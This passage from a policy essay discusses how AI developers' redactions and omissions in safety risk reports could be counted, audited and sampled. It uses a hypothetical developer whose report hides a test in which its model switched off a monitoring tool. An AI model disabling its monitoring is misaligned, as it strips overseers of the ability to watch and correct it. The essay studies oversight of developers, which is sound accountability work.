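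One remedy is for the law to specify what every report must contain, such as a row for each safety test with its name, date, number of trials and number of failures. If Larkfield wanted to hide the result on page 47, it would have to write "monitoring test, 50 trials, failures withheld, trade secret". The toxin test would need a row as well. A developer could no longer improve its figures by being vague, because an empty cell would count as withheld. The law would also have to require numbers wherever possible, since a developer could otherwise fill a cell with "mixed performance".

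Germany's experience gives this reply some support. The Federal Office of Justice could object to thin information about staff training and feedback to users because the law required networks to report on those subjects. Its president said the first reports had fallen short on nearly all the required points, and that several companies improved later ones after the office opened proceedings. The Bundestag then considered a bill to make the reports more informative and easier to compare.

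A list of required contents goes out of date because AI developers regularly find risks that nobody had thought to list. Developers may also focus on the listed items and neglect everything else. The list would therefore need frequent revision, and the form would also need a general question about any other result that would change an informed reader's view of the risk. Developers could interpret that question narrowly, so it would be the weakest part of the form.

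Another response is to make developers declare their omissions. A senior employee at Larkfield would sign a statement that the company had run 31 safety tests on the model, reported 30, and left out no other material result. Hiding the toxin test would then require a false statement, which would raise both q and F in the condition above.

The figures in the declaration depend on what counts as a test. Larkfield could leave out the toxin experiment by calling it "exploratory", or lower the total by counting five tests as one. A workable definition might cover any experiment whose results staff discussed when deciding whether to release the model. Developers would then have to keep better records of those discussions, and some would have fewer of them in writing.

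These two rules would make the objection much weaker, because the figures would count omissions as well as redactions. Without either rule, publishing no redaction count would be safer than ranking developers by one. A developer could still avoid a bad result by not running the test. Larkfield's managers might cancel the toxin test because they expected it to go badly, and then truthfully declare that they had run 30 tests and reported 30. To prevent that, the law would have to require specific tests, which goes well beyond reporting on what developers withhold.

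## How can the figures be checked without publishing the secrets?

An outside reviewer who has the original text can check a developer's redaction figures and publish how many redactions were unjustified without revealing the text. The developer must first fill in a standard form with an entry for each redaction. Omissions don't get an entry, so reviewers need other ways to find them.

### A reporting form

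The table shows a form with eight fields, filled in for page 47 of Larkfield's risk report, which describes the model switching off a monitoring tool. The public would see five of the fields for each redaction and the other three only as totals.

| Field | Entry for page 47 | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Third risk report | Each entry |
| Passage identifier | R31 | Each entry, with the same number printed at the gap |
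| Length | 30 words | Each entry, rounded up to a multiple of ten |
| Ground | Trade secret | Each entry |
| Kind of fact | Test result | Totals only |
| Bears on a risk conclusion | Yes | Totals only |
| Who else has seen it | Safety team, no outsiders | Totals only |
| Expiry date | One year after publication | Each entry |

The first four fields reveal little, because a marked gap already shows its position and rough length. Rounding the length helps with very short gaps, where an exact figure might let a reader guess a supplier's name. If even the ground would help an attacker, the auditor could let Larkfield leave it out of the public entry and count it only in the totals.

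On the expiry date, Larkfield must either publish the passage or give a new reason for withholding it, and readers can check whether it did. The form should offer only a few standard periods, such as six months, one year and two years, because a date chosen for one passage could reveal when a product will launch.

The three fields that appear only as totals would show a competitor which gaps are worth investigating. The totals are still useful, especially if the form combines the ground with the kind of fact:

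| Kind of fact | Trade secrets | Cybersecurity | Public safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or design method | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Business figure | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security arrangement | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Test result | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Personal detail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A journalist who sees this table can ask why one test result was withheld as a trade secret, without knowing that it is on page 47. But if the chapter on testing has only one trade-secret gap, she can work out where the result is. Publishing totals for all of a developer's documents over six months would make that harder. Larkfield could also avoid the question by labelling the result a "design method", but an auditor with the full text would quickly see that the label was false.

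### Europe's standard templates

The EU already makes online platforms report on content moderation in a common format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out templates, which platforms have had to use since July 2025. They must publish machine-readable files and sort their decisions into fixed categories. They can add an "Other" category but must describe it.

The instructions define units with worked examples. If a platform receives one official order about ten posts and another about a single post, it reports two orders and eleven items, so it can't choose whichever number looks better. Platforms also report how many of their decisions were upheld, partially reversed or reversed after a complaint. A platform that corrects a report must label the new version clearly and keep every version public for at least five years. A form for AI developers could copy all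 these rules, with passages and words as the two units.

Platforms published the first of these reports by the end of February 2026. They also have to record individual moderation decisions in a public database, and the report templates now use the same categories as the database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this will help people find mismatches between the reports and the database.

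*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025. The table gives six platforms' figures for decisions they took on their own initiative under their own rules, and the two columns should match.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the report |
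|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Snapchat's mismatch went the other way for decisions that followed notices of illegal content, with 1,755,538 in the database and 2,961 in the report. This looks more like the result of different procedures than an attempt to flatter the company. Some platforms also ignored the template. YouTube, for example, supplied a link to a PDF instead of its number of users. A tidy report is poor evidence of good records, since X scored 4.67 out of 5 for its report and 1 out of 5 for its database entries.

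The common format made errors in the figures much easier to find, though it didn't make the figures accurate. An AI developer should likewise calculate its totals from the individual entries on its form, so that an auditor can add up the entries again. A match would not prove that the entries or the totals are true, because both would come from the developer. Phone companies and courts, by contrast, count wiretaps separately.

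A European Union rule on redactions also comes close to what AI developers would need. *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a chapter of the Digital Services Act, lets the largest platforms and search engines remove sensitive information from their published risk assessments, but requires them to send regulators the complete version with their reasons. The European Commission tells them to justify each redaction to regulators and to mark it visibly in the public version, because readers can't tell from "silent redactions" whether anything is missing.

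A platform can call information confidential only if it meets three conditions:

- few people know it;
- its disclosure could cause serious harm;
- the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in publication.

Page 47 might meet the first two conditions, since Larkfield could lose a contract, but it would probably fail the third. The Commission can treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the act. It doesn't tell platforms in its guidance to publish redaction totals, but regulators have what they would need to check such totals.

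### The audit, step by step

An audit depends on records that staff make when they withhold information. An employee should fill in the form when she removes a passage, because months later she may remember a better reason than the real one. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, for lacking such records and truly independent verification.

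The developer must also keep the original text, as California already requires for five years. Larkfield could send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day it publishes the redacted one, so that the auditor can later check that nobody has altered the original. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a different code. Larkfield should hash the whole report rather than each passage, because someone with the hash of a short redacted passage could guess that it reads "three of fifty trials", calculate the code for those words and see whether it matches.

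The auditor then needs to read the original without creating a new way for it to leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of AI developers' safety and security. It suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the most sensitive material.

The auditor checks that the form is complete before judging any redaction. Software can compare the original with the published version and list every difference. Each difference should be either an ordinary edit or a redaction listed on the form. The auditor also recalculates the totals.

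If there are too many redactions to read them all, the auditor draws a random sample after Larkfield has submitted the form, so Larkfield can't tidy up only the entries it expects someone to check. For each redaction in the sample, the auditor decides whether it was justified, too broad or unjustified, and separately whether the entry describes it correctly. The rules have to specify in advance which verdicts count towards the overturn rate, because the choice can change the rate greatly, as it did for the Opus 4.6 report.

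Larkfield can correct factual errors before the verdicts are final. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors record such responses and send unresolved disputes to a process such as arbitration. The auditor then publishes the number of redactions, the sample size, the overturn rate and how many times it reached each verdict. Larkfield publishes the passages that it had no good reason to withhold.

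### How many redactions should a reviewer read?

Suppose a developer has made N redactions, k of them unjustified, and a reviewer reads n chosen at random. The probability that the reviewer finds no unjustified redaction is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of 100 redactions are unjustified and the reviewer reads 20, the probability is 9.5 per cent. The reviewer therefore finds at least one about 90 per cent of the time.

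If a share p of a very large pool of redactions is unjustified, the probability that a random sample of n contains no unjustified ones is close to (1 − p)^n. If 5 per cent were unjustified, a sample of 60 would contain none only 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 60 redactions can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 5 per cent. This limit is roughly 3/n. However, in a pool of 2,000 redactions, nearly 100 could still be unjustified.

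A reviewer who finds six unjustified redactions in a sample of 60 would publish an overturn rate of 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 21 per cent. The reviewer should publish that range too, or readers will take a fall from 10 to 7 per cent the next year as progress when it may be due to chance.

Samples are good at detecting common abuse and bad at detecting a single serious case:

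| Redactions | Unjustified | Redactions read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 1 | 38 | 95% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 100% |

Larkfield's auditor would have to read 38 of the 40 redactions to have a 95 per cent chance of reading the one on page 47, and reading all 40 would take little more work. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report had only five redactions, and METR read them all. A random sample would have had no advantage and could have missed something.

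Sampling makes sense when a regulator is checking a year's worth of documents from every developer, or when a developer has removed hundreds of names and telephone numbers. Even then, the auditor should read every redaction that the developer says bears on a risk conclusion, and sample only the rest. The sample would also show whether staff had wrongly marked important passages as unimportant.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every unjustified redaction they read. If they recognise only half, the 90 per cent chance in the first example falls to about 66 per cent.

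### Finding omissions

Larkfield's toxin test can't turn up in a sample of redactions, however large, because Larkfield didn't redact it. The auditor has to start from other records and check them against the report. Financial auditors look for missing sales in this way, by picking deliveries from the warehouse's records and checking that each one appears in the accounts. Larkfield's auditor could take the list of experiments from the company's computer logs and look for each one in the report.

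Checking the figures is easier if a rule specifies what the report must contain. Anthropic's policy calls for test results and any other considerations material to its risk analysis, which gives an auditor more to check against.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power. A large amount of unexplained computing could reveal a model the company never mentioned. Compute accounting would be less likely to reveal the toxin test, because testing a finished model uses far less computing power than training one. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

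They describe four levels of assurance for audits. The last column applies their descriptions to Larkfield.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Would it find the toxin test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Probably not, because the auditor mostly trusts what the company says |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Perhaps, because the auditor can detect cherry-picked results in the areas examined |
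| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Probably, because the auditor can detect most concealment |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Almost certainly, even if the company tries hard to deceive the auditor |

The first two levels are possible now, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. So an auditor can check redactions thoroughly today, but can't yet rule out a determined effort to hide a test.

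Asking employees may be an easier way to find a test omitted from the report. Anthropic employees who receive the unredacted reports can spot a bad redaction, but they wouldn't learn about a test that isn't in any version. The people who ran the test would know, so an auditor should ask staff who run tests to list them, then compare the lists with the report. Some staff may speak up without being asked, and Anthropic says it won't impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

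Legal protection for such employees varies. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois requires large developers to give officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports. Covered employees there may also use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers.

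Officials can also compare a public report with what the developer told them in confidence. The California law published by Counsel Stack requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Illinois General Assembly's bill has a similar rule. If Larkfield's summary included the toxin test and its public risk report didn't, an official could ask why. This check works only if the test was part of an assessment of internal use and Larkfield was more honest with the state than with the public.

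### Who should do the checking?

No type of auditor is best in every respect. In the table, "clearance" means permission to read classified information, which a few redactions may involve.

| Auditor | Independence | Clearance | Capacity | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Doesn't need the developer's business, but may face political pressure | Can get it for its own staff | Often short of experts | Fines and orders, if the law provides them |
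| Government AI security institute | Publicly funded, but may need the developer's cooperation | Easiest to arrange | Knows how to test models, less about trade secrets | Usually none of its own |
| Accredited private auditor | The developer usually pays | Possible for some staff | Can grow with demand, but few exist | Can publish a critical opinion, but can't fine anyone |
| Evaluator chosen by the developer | Needs the developer to keep inviting it | Uncertain | Knows the models well, but is small | Publicity, if its contract allows it |

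Regulators have the strongest sanctions but can fall behind, as the EPA has with chemical companies' claims. An evaluator chosen by the developer can start at once, but the developer might not invite a harsh one back. Anthropic tries to limit this problem through its policy on outside reviewers. Their revenue, reputation and success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who are free to publish concerns about the company's conduct during the review.

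Accredited auditors would have a similar problem if developers chose and paid them. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's yearly fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. They want auditors to be paid in ways that don't depend on the companies being audited, and they want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

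Companies are moving faster than these plans. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the White House's deal with the companies has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could profit from stricter rules, but her question is fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. This would happen if a friendly auditor reported an overturn rate of zero.

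Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could write the common form and its counting rules even if someone else did the audits.

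The most practical arrangement would probably be for an accredited auditor to read all of a developer's redactions each year, with a government institute taking any that required clearance. The regulator would then review a random sample of the auditor's verdicts, including those that favoured the developer, and impose any fines. If it disagreed with many of the verdicts, it could ask for a new auditor.

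Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Outside auditors may therefore struggle with parts of their job, but checking redactions should be easier, because an auditor doesn't need the latest testing methods to see that a result such as three failures in fifty trials isn't a trade secret.
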